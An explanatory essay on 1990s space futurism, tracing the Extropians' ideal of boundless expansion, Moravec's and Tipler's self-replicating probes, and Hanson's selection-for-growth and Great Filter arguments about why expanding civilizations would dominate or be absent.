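# Cosmic expansion, computronium and selection for growth in 1990s futurism

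## The people and ideas behind 1990s space futurism

Space futurism in the 1990s was speculation about what intelligent machines would do once they could live and build away from Earth. Its writers expected such machines to spread from star to star and turn the asteroids and planets they found into factories, computers and more machines. The central figures were a roboticist, an economist trained in physics and a philosopher who ran a magazine, and they argued by e-mail with several hundred programmers, scientists and libertarians.

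This literature and later interpretations of it mix four claims. The first is that expansion is good. The second is that those who expand will come to dominate, whether or not that is good. The third is that rivals force one another to grow, even where each would rather stop. The fourth is that energy and matter help with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent would want more of them. A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs its own evidence.

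In the 1970s, American journalists and politicians talked a great deal about limits. The Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth*, presented in March 1972, was followed by a debate over whether industrial society would have to stop growing. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray follows some of the people who rejected that premise. One was Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who in 1969 asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right home for an expanding technological civilization. He came to think it was not, designed self-contained settlements for open space, and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion. K. Eric Drexler, a student at MIT, worked as his research assistant before turning from space colonies to molecular engineering. According to McCray, the enthusiasm had begun to move from outer space to cyberspace by 1990. The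 writers of the 1990s were interested in both.

### The people and where they met

Hans Moravec, born in Austria in 1948 and raised mostly in Montreal, was a roboticist who forecast superhuman machines. He knew at first hand how poorly the robots of his day got around a room. His curriculum vitae, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, describes his 1980 Stanford doctorate, for which a robot with a television camera took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. He then directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, for twenty-five years. He also had a long interest in space hardware, and in 1977 he published a design for a "skyhook", a very long cable turning in orbit that would lift cargo without rockets.

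Robin Hanson studied physics and worked as a programmer before he turned to the subject. He earned his first degree, in physics, in 1981 and two master's degrees, in physics and in the conceptual foundations of science, in 1984, according to Closer to Truth's *Robin Hanson*. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, and in 1990 helped design an internal betting market at Xanadu, a Californian project to build a worldwide hypertext network. Drexler was a consultant to the same project. Hanson received his doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997, and was a postdoctoral researcher in health policy at Berkeley when he released his paper on interstellar colonization. He joined the economics faculty at George Mason in 1999.

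Max More gave the circle its name and its meeting places. He grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organization that freezes people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), More then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and in August or September 1988 he and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*.

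The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. More (1998) defines it in *The Extropian Principles* as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and describes Extropians as people who seek to increase it. Most of them were also radical libertarians. Goertzel, a critic who knew one member of the group closely, thought their combination of technological optimism and hostility to government made them unusual.

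Their numbers were modest. In *Up, up and away*, McClellan (1995) reported about 360 paid members and another 500 people on the mailing list. Goertzel says the magazine *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The gap may only mean that many more people read the magazine than became members or joined the mailing list.

Moravec and More were connected early through the magazine. Its second issue carried More's review of Moravec's book *Mind Children*, according to Reboil's *Extropy*. In March 1993 it printed Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), though Moravec's curriculum vitae gives the date as January. The table of contents in Neural's *Extropy n.2* shows that Moravec appeared alongside Hal Finney on electronic cash, More on using technology to transform oneself, J. Storrs Hall on molecular-scale computers, and an interview with Mark Miller of Xanadu.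 In April 1994 Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference of More's Extropy Institute.

According to More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997), the mailing list dates from 1991. Hanson used it on 17 March 1998 to announce *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), with an abstract and a link to the paper. That year, the first issue of what is now the Journal of Evolution and Technology carried an article by Moravec, and the second carried one by Hanson.

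More told McClellan that an article had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility". That is a low standard for a forecast, but it suits what Drexler called exploratory engineering, the design of things that nobody can build with present tools. Much of this literature is best read as work of that kind. A sound exploratory design shows that physics permits something, but not that anyone will do it. The case that someone would do it depended on the arguments about competition.

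### Five working ideas

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. Since each copy can do the same, a single launch could spread probes across a galaxy. The idea of a self-replicating machine comes from work by the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. A machine that carries a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use one description twice. The machine first follows the description as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine.

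If the number of probes doubles with each round of copying, 37 rounds turn one probe into more than a hundred billion, roughly one for every star in a galaxy like ours. This growth is why some people found the absence of alien probes puzzling. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, described solar-powered robot factories closer to Earth, in the asteroids, that make parts for more robots and factories. He added that this works only if the factories reproduce faster than they wear out.

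A Dyson sphere is a swarm or shell of structures that captures most of a star's light. Earth, by comparison, intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the sphere in 1960 as something astronomers could look for, since a civilization that used all that light would have to shed the energy again as heat, which would show up in the infrared. Capturing that much light would require taking a planet apart for material. Dyson estimated that the mass of Jupiter would make a shell two or three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun.

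Molecular manufacturing means building objects by placing molecules, and eventually single atoms, where a design calls for them. Drexler sketched a route to it in a 1981 paper. Engineers would learn to design proteins, use them as tiny machines, and use those machines to make better ones, until they could build to an exact atomic specification. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he brought the idea to general readers, describing molecular machines that follow computer code and can copy themselves. Chip makers work from the top down, laying material on and etching it away. Drexler wanted to build from the bottom up, which would leave no waste and allow objects to be taken apart and their pieces reused. The idea appeals to people thinking about space because it would turn almost any rock with the right elements into raw material.

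The space futurists relied on Drexler's proposal even though it was, and remained, controversial. McCray reports that supporters had to model many of the devices on computers because no laboratory could build them, and that the scientists and officials who put together the US government's nanotechnology programme in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contribution.

An upload is a human mind copied into a computer. McCray traces the idea to a 1929 book by J. D. Bernal, and Moravec's 1978 essay describes a procedure for it. In the essay, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, works out the structure of a clump of about a hundred neurons and writes a program that behaves the same way. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the clump. The patient then presses a button a few times to switch between the clump and its simulation. If there is no difference, the surgeon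 removes the clump and starts on the next one, until the whole brain is gone and the mind runs on a computer.

Uploading a mind is like moving to a new phone, where the contacts, photographs and settings turn up on different hardware and the owner carries on. But the old phone still works afterwards and nobody thinks the two are the same phone, which raises the worry that an upload would only be a copy of the person. Moravec's clump-by-clump method seems designed to address that worry, since two complete minds never exist during the operation, though he welcomes copies once it is over. Uploads matter for space because they need no air or food and a laser can send them from one computer to another. Moravec called the process "downloading" in 1992, but "uploading" is the term that lasted.

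A selection effect is a change in the makeup of a population that occurs because some types outlast or outspread others, without anyone choosing it. For example, the first fifty runners to pass the thirty-kilometre mark of a big marathon will all be fast, because the slower runners are further back. Colonization adds inheritance. A colony that founds other colonies can pass on its habits, so habits that keep colonists at the front become more common there with each generation. Hanson applied the term to the outermost edge of a spreading wave of colonists. Moravec had a looser version twenty years earlier, when he wrote that societies able to "sustain the most rapid expansion dominate sooner or later". As with the marathon, observers can learn very little about those behind from those at the front, and being in front is no evidence of a good way to live.

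### Reaching territory and using it

"Resource acquisition" can mean two things. A farmer who wants a bigger harvest can buy the next field, or she can drain and irrigate the one she has. In space, the first means reaching new territory, such as another star system. The second means making fuller use of territory already held, by catching more of the star's light or getting more computing out of each tonne of rock.

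Moravec (1992) opened *Pigs in Cyberspace* by predicting that organizations of robots would first homestead raw nature. As they grew, a shrinking fraction of their territory would be undeveloped frontier, and competitive success would depend increasingly on using the matter and space already available in "ever more refined and useful forms". He compared this refinement to the miniaturization that had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators.

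Geometry supports the first half of this claim. If a civilization fills a sphere around its home star, a tenfold increase in radius multiplies the surface by a hundred and the volume by a thousand, so nearly all of its territory soon lies well inside the edge. The second half holds for those inside, but a colonist at the edge still has empty space ahead and may do better by moving on than by improving anything.

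The two kinds of growth also have different limits. Travel speed, which can't exceed the speed of light, limits how fast anyone can reach new territory, and someone else may get there first. The physics of matter and energy and the skill of the designers limit how well anyone can use the resources they have. A civilization could enclose its own star and never leave, or it could send probes through the whole galaxy that take from each star system only what they need to build the next few probes.

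The texts often combine reaching new territory with using it, so the distinction is easy to miss. Moravec's 1978 essay closes on a civilization that does both, spreading outward from the Sun while "converting non-life into mind". The technologies are easier to separate. Probes are for reaching territory, while the Dyson sphere and molecular manufacturing are mainly ways of using it. Uploading helps with both, since a mind in a computer is easier to send and takes fewer resources to maintain. An argument that the fastest travellers inherit the frontier therefore doesn't establish whether they rebuild the planets they pass, and the possibility that a rebuilt planet could support a vast number of minds is not by itself a reason to hurry to the next star.

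### The main texts in order

- 1978: Moravec writes *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, which reaches print in January 1982.
- 1981: Drexler publishes his first paper on molecular engineering, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.
- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- August/September 1988: More and Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy*.
- October 1988: Harvard University Press publishes Moravec's *Mind Children*.
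- April 1992: Moravec completes *Pigs in Cyberspace* as an informal report.
- March 1993: *Extropy* prints *Pigs in Cyberspace*.
- 30 April 1994: Moravec delivers *The Age of Robots* as the keynote speech of the first Extropy Institute conference.
- 17 March 1998: Hanson announces *Burning the Cosmic Commons* on the Extropians mailing list.

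## The Extropian ideal of boundless expansion

Whether expansion is good is a question of values, which evidence about who would win a race to the stars can't answer. The fullest answer from the 1990s is in the Extropian Principles, a short manifesto that More wrote and revised throughout the decade. When More posted version 2.6 to the mailing list in July 1996, he said it explained the attitudes that people calling themselves Extropians held "in common to various degrees". Hanson replied the next day that he had long been curious how far people on the list actually held them, and More said he wanted to find out more too. The Principles are good evidence of More's views but weaker evidence of those of the several hundred subscribers.

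### From "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress"

The earliest wording here comes from version 2.01, dated 7 August 1992, in a partial copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. More listed expansion first in that version, and it stayed first in 1996 and 1998, though the wording changed.

| | Version 2.01 (1992) | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
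| What to seek | intelligence, wisdom, "personal power" | intelligence, wisdom, "effectiveness" | same as 1996 |
| Lifespan | "unlimited" | "unlimited" | "indefinite" |
| Limits to remove | natural, social, biological, psychological | political, cultural, biological, psychological | same as 1996 |
| Space | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" | same as 1996 |

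The changes between 1992 and 1996 mostly made the principle easier to defend. "Personal power", which can mean power over other people, became "effectiveness", which is closer to getting things done. "Infinite existence", a state that physics may rule out, became "advancing without end", which is more of a direction. Max More probably made these changes by about 1994, since version 2.5 already has the later wording and one member, Elaine Walker, found a copy of it in a multimedia work from that year.

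The new name came with version 3.0. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, a message of 4 September, More (1998) asked the list for comments on a first draft that had seven principles instead of five. He wanted to tone the style down slightly "so that it feels more sober", but he kept the sentence about expanding into the universe word for word. In his summary of the principle, only the title and the desired lifespan became more modest. Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, wrote that she had been chanting "Boundless Expansion" for years and found its loss depressing. Getting into space was the focus of her life, and she doubted that the "practical optimism" of the new version would get anyone there.

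In June 2000, More explained that he had dropped the old name because a number of people disliked it for giving the impression that Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe" (More 2000). He still thought "expansion" conveyed the idea of many different paths of progress better than the new name did, and he asked for a way to keep that meaning without the paving and "perhaps imperialist" connotations.

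This recollection came two years after the event and was probably incomplete. More was already looking for a new name in August 1996, and the problem he mentioned then was that people kept inventing an Extropian principle of "boundless optimism". The Observer, for example, had introduced its 1995 cover story, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), as a report on "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". In the same 1996 exchange, More rejected "boundless evolution" as a name because he wanted a word that meant things getting better, and he agreed with another member, Eric Watt Forste, that evolution is a value-neutral term.

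The replies to More in June 2000 show how differently members understood the ideal. Anders Sandberg (2000) preferred the old name to the new one and thought a bad image was no reason to abandon a good term. Michael Lorrey (2000) partly blamed another member, Robert Bradbury, whose proposals for dismantling solar systems to build computers were "probably the epitome" of paving over the universe. But Lorrey liked many of Bradbury's ideas and mostly blamed the public for associating "expansion" with urban sprawl. He wanted Extropians to talk about turning the universe into gardens and parks. Gardens and parks also take up land, so this changes what people do with the territory more than how much of it they take.

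Ken Clements presented expansion as inevitable rather than justifying it. In a message that Bradbury (2000) quoted in a joking reply, he wrote that paving over was "what the Universe wants to do", and that it did not matter whether anyone was for or against it. This turns a value into a prediction, and even a correct prediction would give nobody a reason to welcome the result, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good. More's own text did this slightly in 1996, when he wrote that the future "will bring a graduation from Earth". The 1998 version has the milder "We expect life to move beyond the confines of the Earth". In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) wrote explicitly that extropy was not "a real entity or force", only a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish.

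### The argument for growth without limits

More did not set out his case as a formal argument, but most of the premises are in the 1996 text:

1. Limits on how long people live and how well they think are bad, and people should remove them where they can.
2. Removing these limits takes growth, and growth takes energy and materials.
3. Resource limits "are not immutable".
4. Market prices stop growth from ruining the supply of resources.
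5. Space holds far more energy and material than Earth does.

The conclusion is that people should expand into space and need not plan to stop. Max More left the link between better lives and more resources largely unstated. Without it, the other premises show only that people could keep growing.

The dislike of limits is easiest to accept in the case of ageing and disease. Max More thought it absurd to accept a short life because it was "natural", and doctors already act on the same view when they treat infections. But he also objected to political and cultural limits, some of which exist to protect other people. For example, a law against dumping waste in a river limits what a factory owner can do, but most people downstream would want to keep it.

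"Not immutable" could mean that resource limits can change or that there are none. There is plenty of evidence that they can change. Telephone companies, for example, once needed copper for long-distance lines and now use glass fibre. The economist Julian Simon, whose *The Ultimate Resource* was among the first ten books on More's reading list, argued more generally that scarcity prompts people to find substitutes. But there may still be limits even if they change. In 1998 More replaced the phrase with the statement that Extropians "see no shortage of resources to allow growth", which is a stronger claim, though it sounds calmer.

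Expanding into space would greatly enlarge the supply of resources, but not fast enough to sustain growth at a steady percentage. If energy use started at roughly today's twenty trillion watts and rose by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in about 1,550 years. After another 1,300 years, it would equal about the output of all the stars in the galaxy. A ship could travel at most 1,300 light years in that time, and the galaxy is around 100,000 light years across. "Advancing without end" could therefore mean slower growth or better use of existing resources, but it can't mean consuming a few per cent more every year forever.

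The argument about markets is that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it, switch to something else or pay inventors to find an alternative. More concluded that prices prevent "any need for a brake on growth and progress". This works only if somebody owns the material and charges for it. More knew this, and told McClellan that anybody could pollute the oceans and the air "without having to pay for it". He proposed turning both into private property.

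His second safeguard was that people who expect to live for centuries will take better care of things. In 1996 he wrote that longer lives "will foster wisdom and foresight". In 1998 he changed "will" to "may". The weaker claim seems right, since there is no evidence yet from people who have lived that long.

### Other people's property and nobody's property

The ideal of boundless expansion did not permit Extropians to take what belonged to others. In the 1996 version of his principles, More asked for tolerance and self-restraint, called coercion "unacceptable" even for the supposed good of the whole, and wrote that Extropians "seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled". In 1998 he added a call for "trade not domination". The text forbids imperialism in the sense of conquering people, and More was right to worry that the name of his first principle suggested otherwise.

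Coercion needs a victim, however, and most of the matter in space has no known owner or inhabitant. Suppose one crew reaches an empty star system and takes every planet apart for materials. A second crew, which set out before anyone knew about the first, arrives a century later and finds nothing left to use. The first crew has coerced nobody and stolen nothing, so it seems to have kept to the Principles, but many people would still feel that it took too much.

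More did not write a rule for such cases. One book on his reading list, David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, contains a relevant rule that a person should not improve their own position by making others worse off than if that person had not been there. By that rule, the first crew may owe the second something, because the planets would still be there without the first crew. But More warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it.

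More's remedy for the oceans suggests that he would want private owners in space too. An owner who planned to live for ten thousand years would have some reason not to waste an asteroid. But somebody would have to decide who owned which asteroid and get everyone else to respect the decision. In 1996 More was so hostile to central authority that it is hard to see who could have done this. The 1998 version is more favorable to "the rule of law", but it doesn't explain how law would reach another star. Without a shared system of property titles, the resources would go to whoever arrived first. Hanson was also working out the consequences of such a race in 1998.

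Nothing in the Principles gives lifeless matter a claim to be left alone. Someone who wanted Saturn's rings left as they are could at best appeal to the 1996 definition of extropy, which included "experience" and "diversity", and argue that a sky full of identical machinery would have less of both than today's sky. The 1998 definition omitted both words.

### Whether growth in wisdom needs more territory

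Max More put wisdom and expansion into the universe under the same principle, as if someone who wanted one would naturally want the other. But a community of uploaded scholars with enough energy could live around a single star and spend a million years on mathematics, arguments about how to live and careful improvements to their own minds. They would become far wiser without taking up any more space.

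It would be strange to call this stagnation, since the scholars have gained intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, live long lives and are still advancing. They lack only expansion into the universe. More remarked in 2000 that expansion meant diverse ways of making progress, which suggests that he might have accepted them as fellow Extropians. But his rhetoric suggests otherwise. In 1996 he wrote, "Where others say enough is enough, we say: Forward! Upward! Outward!", and he kept the line in 1998. His opposition to coercion would at least have required him to leave them alone.

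The scholars might have good reasons to want more territory. More matter would let them build bigger minds or more of them, and perhaps some problems are too hard for any mind that one star can power. But distance reduces the benefit. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a reply to a question sent there would take over eight years to arrive. Colleagues around other stars might make discoveries worth waiting for, but they could not think together with those at home in any ordinary sense.

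Safety is a better reason to leave, since stars eventually die. The Sun has about five billion years left, and even a wise community will die if it stays beside it forever. But to survive, the scholars need only another star and perhaps a few more in reserve, rather than a whole galaxy.

The desire for endless life makes the ideal's demand for resources hard to satisfy. A being that wants to live forever can always use more fuel, and every star it fails to collect is burning fuel that it could have saved for later. Wanting only to become wiser gives a being no such reason to collect stars without limit. More's change from an "unlimited" to an "indefinite" lifespan reduces the demand, because a life with no fixed end date requires much less than a life that never ends, though nothing suggests that he made the change for this reason. The later argument that resources help with almost any goal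 would give a being that seeks only wisdom a reason to value another star, but reaching the star would still have to be worth the effort.

### Expansion as an ideology

The best-known recent critics of the Extropians, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, treat them as part of a larger group of seven movements, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym starts with transhumanism and Extropianism and ends with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made today. Gebru and Torres set out their case in a 2024 paper. According to Morris, a writer who counts Torres among his main influences, they argue that these movements have deep roots in eugenics, especially in its attempts to define intelligence, and have authoritarian implications.

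The Principles offer some support for this criticism. In his definition of extropy, More put intelligence first. He also wanted to advance evolution "to new peaks" and looked forward to posthumans with unprecedented abilities. People who rank living things this way may come to see whatever ranks lower as raw material. The ban on coercion also protects less than it appears to. If private owners held all the air, as More proposed, they could deny it to someone who couldn't pay, perhaps without coercing anyone by his standards.

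Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, attacks the promise of endless growth more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that much of what technology billionaires promise in space is physically implausible, and that the promise gives them an excuse to neglect problems on Earth. Some of those billionaires use language close to More's. Fortune (2026) reported that when SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote of "scaling to make a sentient sun" and of extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Fortune also found the words about consciousness in the mission statement of the company's stock-market filing that May. SpaceX sells rocket launches and profits if people believe these claims, which is a reason to check them carefully but does not make them false.

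Defenders have objected mainly to grouping the seven views under one label. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questioned whether the label is informative. Others complained that it implies anyone who accepts one of the views believes them all, and that it leaves out the left-wing supporters each movement has had. Torres has replied that someone can hold one of the views without being a "TESCREAList".

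Extropianism and longtermism had some people in common, but their doctrines differ. In 1998 More thanked both Bradbury and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose later work did much to shape longtermism, for comments on drafts of the Principles. More did not add up the happiness of future people and weigh the total against the interests of people alive now, so criticism of such calculations mostly does not apply to him.

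The charge of authoritarianism is also a poor fit for More. The eugenics programmes of the twentieth century used state power to sterilize people against their will, and More rejected state coercion in the same document in which he called for better minds. The complaint about ranking people by intelligence is stronger against his text, because a voluntary programme can rank people too. In response to the charge of neglecting Earth, More told McClellan that Extropians planned to come back after going into space, "so we need to preserve this place". Becker could fairly answer that planning to come back is easier than preserving Earth.

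These critics would have to persuade more people than just the Extropians. Even if most people decided that expansion was a bad ideal and stayed at home, More's principles would leave a minority free to go.

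## Why one expanding civilization would be enough

A single group that launches self-copying probes may be enough to spread them through the galaxy, even if a million other civilizations are content to stay at home. The argument doesn't depend on expansion being good, or even on most advanced beings wanting it. But the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, and if one such group is enough, it is odd that nobody seems to have reached us.

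This puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" in conversation in 1950, but Gray points out in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* that he never published anything on the subject and seems to have meant only that travel between stars might not be feasible. The argument that aliens don't exist because they aren't here came from Michael Hart in 1975. According to Robert Freitas's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, Hart considered and rejected four explanations for the absence of visitors: that space travel is infeasible, that aliens choose not to come, that they are still on their way, and that they came in the past. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* reports his estimate that a wave of ships could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony paused before building more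 ships.

### Tipler's argument

In 1980 Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, replaced Hart's colonists with machines. His argument has six premises:

1. A civilization that can communicate between the stars will eventually have rockets at least as good as ours and an intelligent machine that can build anything, including a copy of itself.
2. Nearly every star system contains asteroids or similar debris from which the machine could make copies.
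3. The copies make further copies, so the builders pay for only a few probes, and the galaxy fills in less than 300 million years.
4. Most other civilizations, if there are any, had a head start of far more than 300 million years.
5. At least one of them would have launched a probe.
6. There is no such probe in the solar system.

Tipler concluded that we are probably the only intelligent species in the galaxy. To anyone who thought aliens would rather send radio messages, he replied that a machine could build something in orbit that nobody could overlook. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his example, a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across.

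At 1 per cent of the speed of light, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 10 million years, about 0.1 per cent of the galaxy's age. If the stars on the route are ten light years apart, each hop takes a thousand years, and stopping for another thousand years at each star to build copies only doubles the total. For very fast probes, the stops take up most of the time. Tipler told The Independent that probes moving at 90 per cent of light speed might need five years between stars and a century to copy themselves, which works out at about 3 million years for the whole galaxy.

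His figures for slow probes are less consistent. In a reply to critics printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* in March 1982, he said he had assumed 30 kilometres per second. At that speed a straight crossing takes about a billion years. The figure of 300 million years fits the 100 kilometres per second that the astronomer Frank Drake, one of his critics, attributed to him. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) gave 100 million years for probes that need 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, which looks about ten times too short. But even a billion years is no more than a tenth of the galaxy's age, so these discrepancies don't affect the conclusion.

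Tipler and Drake also disagreed about cost. Tipler estimated that a slow probe with a payload of a thousand tons would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion, if fuel made up most of the bill and cost as much as gasoline. Drake doubted that anyone would pay for results 100,000 years away. To get results within about a century, a probe would have to travel at a tenth of light speed, and he calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. Tipler answered that a probe driven by nuclear explosions could do this for about $100 trillion, and that the price might fall to $100 billion if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages for four centuries. For this trend he relied on Julian Simon, the economist on More's reading list.

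The resources a launch requires determine who can be the exception. Most of a large country would have to agree to a launch that took a century of its energy, whereas a wealthy hobbyist who could pay for one would need no one else's consent.

### From an exception to a rule

Suppose a thousand civilizations arise, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of launching self-replicating probes. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. At least one almost certainly expands, and a star picked at random long afterwards would probably have the expanders' machines around it, even though about 990 of the thousand civilizations never launched any.

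"Someone will expand" is therefore a much weaker claim than "advanced life expands", and we can't infer from it what any particular civilization will do, including our own. If there is only one civilization and it has a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that anyone expands is also 1 per cent.

People soon began to state the argument in the stronger form. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), a digest of the debate, reported Tipler's view that the first intelligent civilization would "inevitably" colonize the universe. Freitas attacked the argument in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), describing it as a claim that an intelligent species "must" achieve high technology and go on to colonize the galaxy. A more recent conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, describes "any technologically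 capable species" as developing self-replicating machines.

In 2007, Tipler moved from one form of the argument to the other within a few paragraphs. He began with the low price of a single probe and wrote that almost any motive we can imagine would lead a species to launch it. He then argued that every intelligent species will want to survive and will therefore leave its planet, because stars eventually destroy their planets. After that, he wrote, "nothing can stop their expansion into interstellar space". But a species needs only a few spare stars to survive, as the community of uploaded scholars did.

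Drake had complained in 1982 that Tipler was too ready "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". The complaint has less force against the weaker claim, because with enough civilizations even an unlikely choice becomes nearly certain to occur somewhere. A critic would need the chance per civilization to be extremely small, and Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher at MIT, thought it might be. In the same set of letters, he wrote that he could easily believe the chance of any given species paying $30 billion for a project with no return for 10,000 years was below one in ten billion. If so, every habitable planet in the galaxy could have intelligent inhabitants and there might still be no probes.

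That probability is extremely small, and it has to hold for every faction as well as every government. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration for a time while competing peoples in Europe went ahead with it. He expected some of our descendants to colonize space even if most preferred to "navel-gaze", as long as their society let people act on different views.

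### Whether aggressive civilizations destroy themselves first

Selection might also work against expansion, before any civilization begins to spread. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a technological civilization either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or loses its territorial and aggressive inclinations. In the passage Hanson quotes, they describe the survivors as the "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis similarly argued that only civilizations that gave up continuous material growth for non-material goals would survive, so the galaxy would contain "stable highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

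The more civilizations there have been, the more reliable this filter has to be. If there have only ever been ten, a filter that let one in a hundred through would probably still leave the galaxy empty of probes. But Sagan and Drake hoped that there were many. In a letter to Physics Today, the pathologist Leonard Ornstein reported Drake's estimates for the factors in the Drake equation. Multiplied together, they give one new communicating civilization a year, or five billion over five billion years. A filter that stopped all but one in a million would still let 5,000 of them through.

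So anyone who believes in a crowded galaxy needs the filter to be very nearly perfect. Sagan and Newman seem to have accepted this, since they wrote that the change of character must apply "with very high precision" to every individual in a civilization. Hanson objected that neither they nor Papagiannis gave any reason to expect such reliability, and he said their theories were closer to wishful thinking than to social science.

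Sagan and Newman's argument has some merit for fast probes like Drake's, which would carry about 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, as much as 240,000 one-megaton bombs. If any small group could launch such a probe, any small group could also devastate a planet, and perhaps only very peaceful or very tightly controlled societies would last long under those conditions. But the argument doesn't apply to Tipler's slow probes. A thousand-ton probe travelling at 30 kilometres per second carries only about a tenth of a megaton of kinetic energy. And as Hanson pointed out, once some people have settled elsewhere, a war at home would no longer end the civilization.

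The link between expansion and aggression is also doubtful. Hanson knew of no correlation between the two once differences in power are taken into account. Crabgrass, for example, will take over a lawn without hostility to its neighbours. He added that even if a crisis left only people with little interest in colonizing, a stronger interest would tend to return over generations as long as people were free to differ. To prevent this, a world government would have to control childbearing, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

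Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, offered another reason for restraint in the 1982 letters. He argued that self-replicating machines would mutate and might compete with their makers or attack them. A wise society would therefore keep them within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light years, of home. This seems a good reason for caution, but it again requires every capable society to be wise.

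A physical obstacle would stop expansion without anybody's cooperation. Jonathan Katz, another correspondent, thought that self-reproducing machines might be impossible to build, and that no one knew enough to rule this out. Drake (1985) suggested that occasional centimetre-sized particles between the stars might destroy a ship moving at a few per cent of light speed, though he admitted that studies of meteors didn't support the idea. Obstacles like these would affect every civilization in the same way, so the chances in the earlier calculation would no longer be independent, and even a billion attempts would fail if probes can't work.

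### The Great Filter

Hanson used the absence of aliens to ask about our own future. In his 1998 essay "The Great Filter", he gave that name to whatever makes it so unlikely that a given piece of dead matter will give rise to a lasting civilization that spreads across space. He listed nine stages, from a suitable star system through simple cells, complex cells, sex and large-brained animals to the present, and finally an "explosion" of colonists. Since none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe appears to have produced such an explosion, the chance of completing all the stages must be lower than about 10⁻²¹.

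Hanson gave our descendants a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding within a million years. If that is about right for civilizations at our stage, the chance of passing all the earlier stages must be about 10⁻¹⁸. If Gerver's estimate of one in ten billion is right instead, that chance need only be as low as about 10⁻¹¹. The empty sky is evidence that the combined chance of passing every stage is tiny, but it doesn't show whether intelligent life rarely appears or rarely expands.

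Earth's history offers some evidence about the earlier stages. Hanson asked readers to imagine having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with average times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone will fail. Among the rare people who succeed, the two hardest locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times harder than the other, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. In the same way, a stage that took evolution half a billion years on Earth might normally take 30 billion or 30 trillion years. Hanson estimated that there had been about nine such hard steps. If each typically takes 30 billion years, one star in a hundred is suitable, and we have a one-in-a-hundred chance of not destroying ourselves soon, that would be enough to explain the silence.

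The essay is best known for concluding that independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would show that the early stages are easy and make it more likely that the hard part is still ahead of us. This follows only if the last stage is hard because of disaster. If most civilizations survive but don't care to spread, life on Mars would be no cause for alarm.

### Grabby aliens

More than twenty years later, Hanson built a model in which expanding civilizations are common across the universe but invisible to us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call them "grabby". A grabby civilization spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, keeps that space unless another grabby civilization takes it, and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there.

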